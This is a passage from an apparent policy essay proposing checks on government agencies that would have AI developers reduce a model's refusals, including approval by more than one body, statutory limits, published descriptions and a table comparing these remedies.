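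Requiring approval from more than one body would make it harder for a single agency to get a dangerous change. The agency would propose reducing the model's refusals, and an office that doesn't report to the agency's leaders would have to agree before the developer started training. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", and he suggested involving branches of government other than the executive. The same reasoning applies to reducing refusals. Two offices that both answer to the president are a weaker check than an agency and a court, although they might still catch mistakes. Urgent changes could take effect at once and expire after 30 days unless the other body approved them.

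| Remedy | Illegal orders | Harmful but legal uses | Hidden changes to refusals | Open-weight models that an agency alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in statute | Punishes them afterward, if someone finds out | Stops those that Congress names | No effect unless the law requires disclosure | Covered |
| Models that refuse clearly illegal orders | Blocks those the model recognizes | No effect | No effect | Covered only if the agency must keep the refusals |
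| Published descriptions | No direct effect | Lets voters and Congress object | Reveals them | Covered only if the agency publishes its own changes |
| Approval by more than one body | Makes it harder to train a model to obey them | Blocks changes that either body opposes | Reveals them to the second body | Covered only if the rule applies to the agency's own engineers |

No single remedy deals with both illegal orders and harmful uses that the law allows, so a government would need at least a statute and a model that refuses clearly illegal orders. Congress has to write the statute, but the Department could use its contracts to require the refusals now, along with published descriptions and approval by a second office. OpenAI's prototype agreement ends in June 2027, and the Department could add all three requirements to whatever replaces it.
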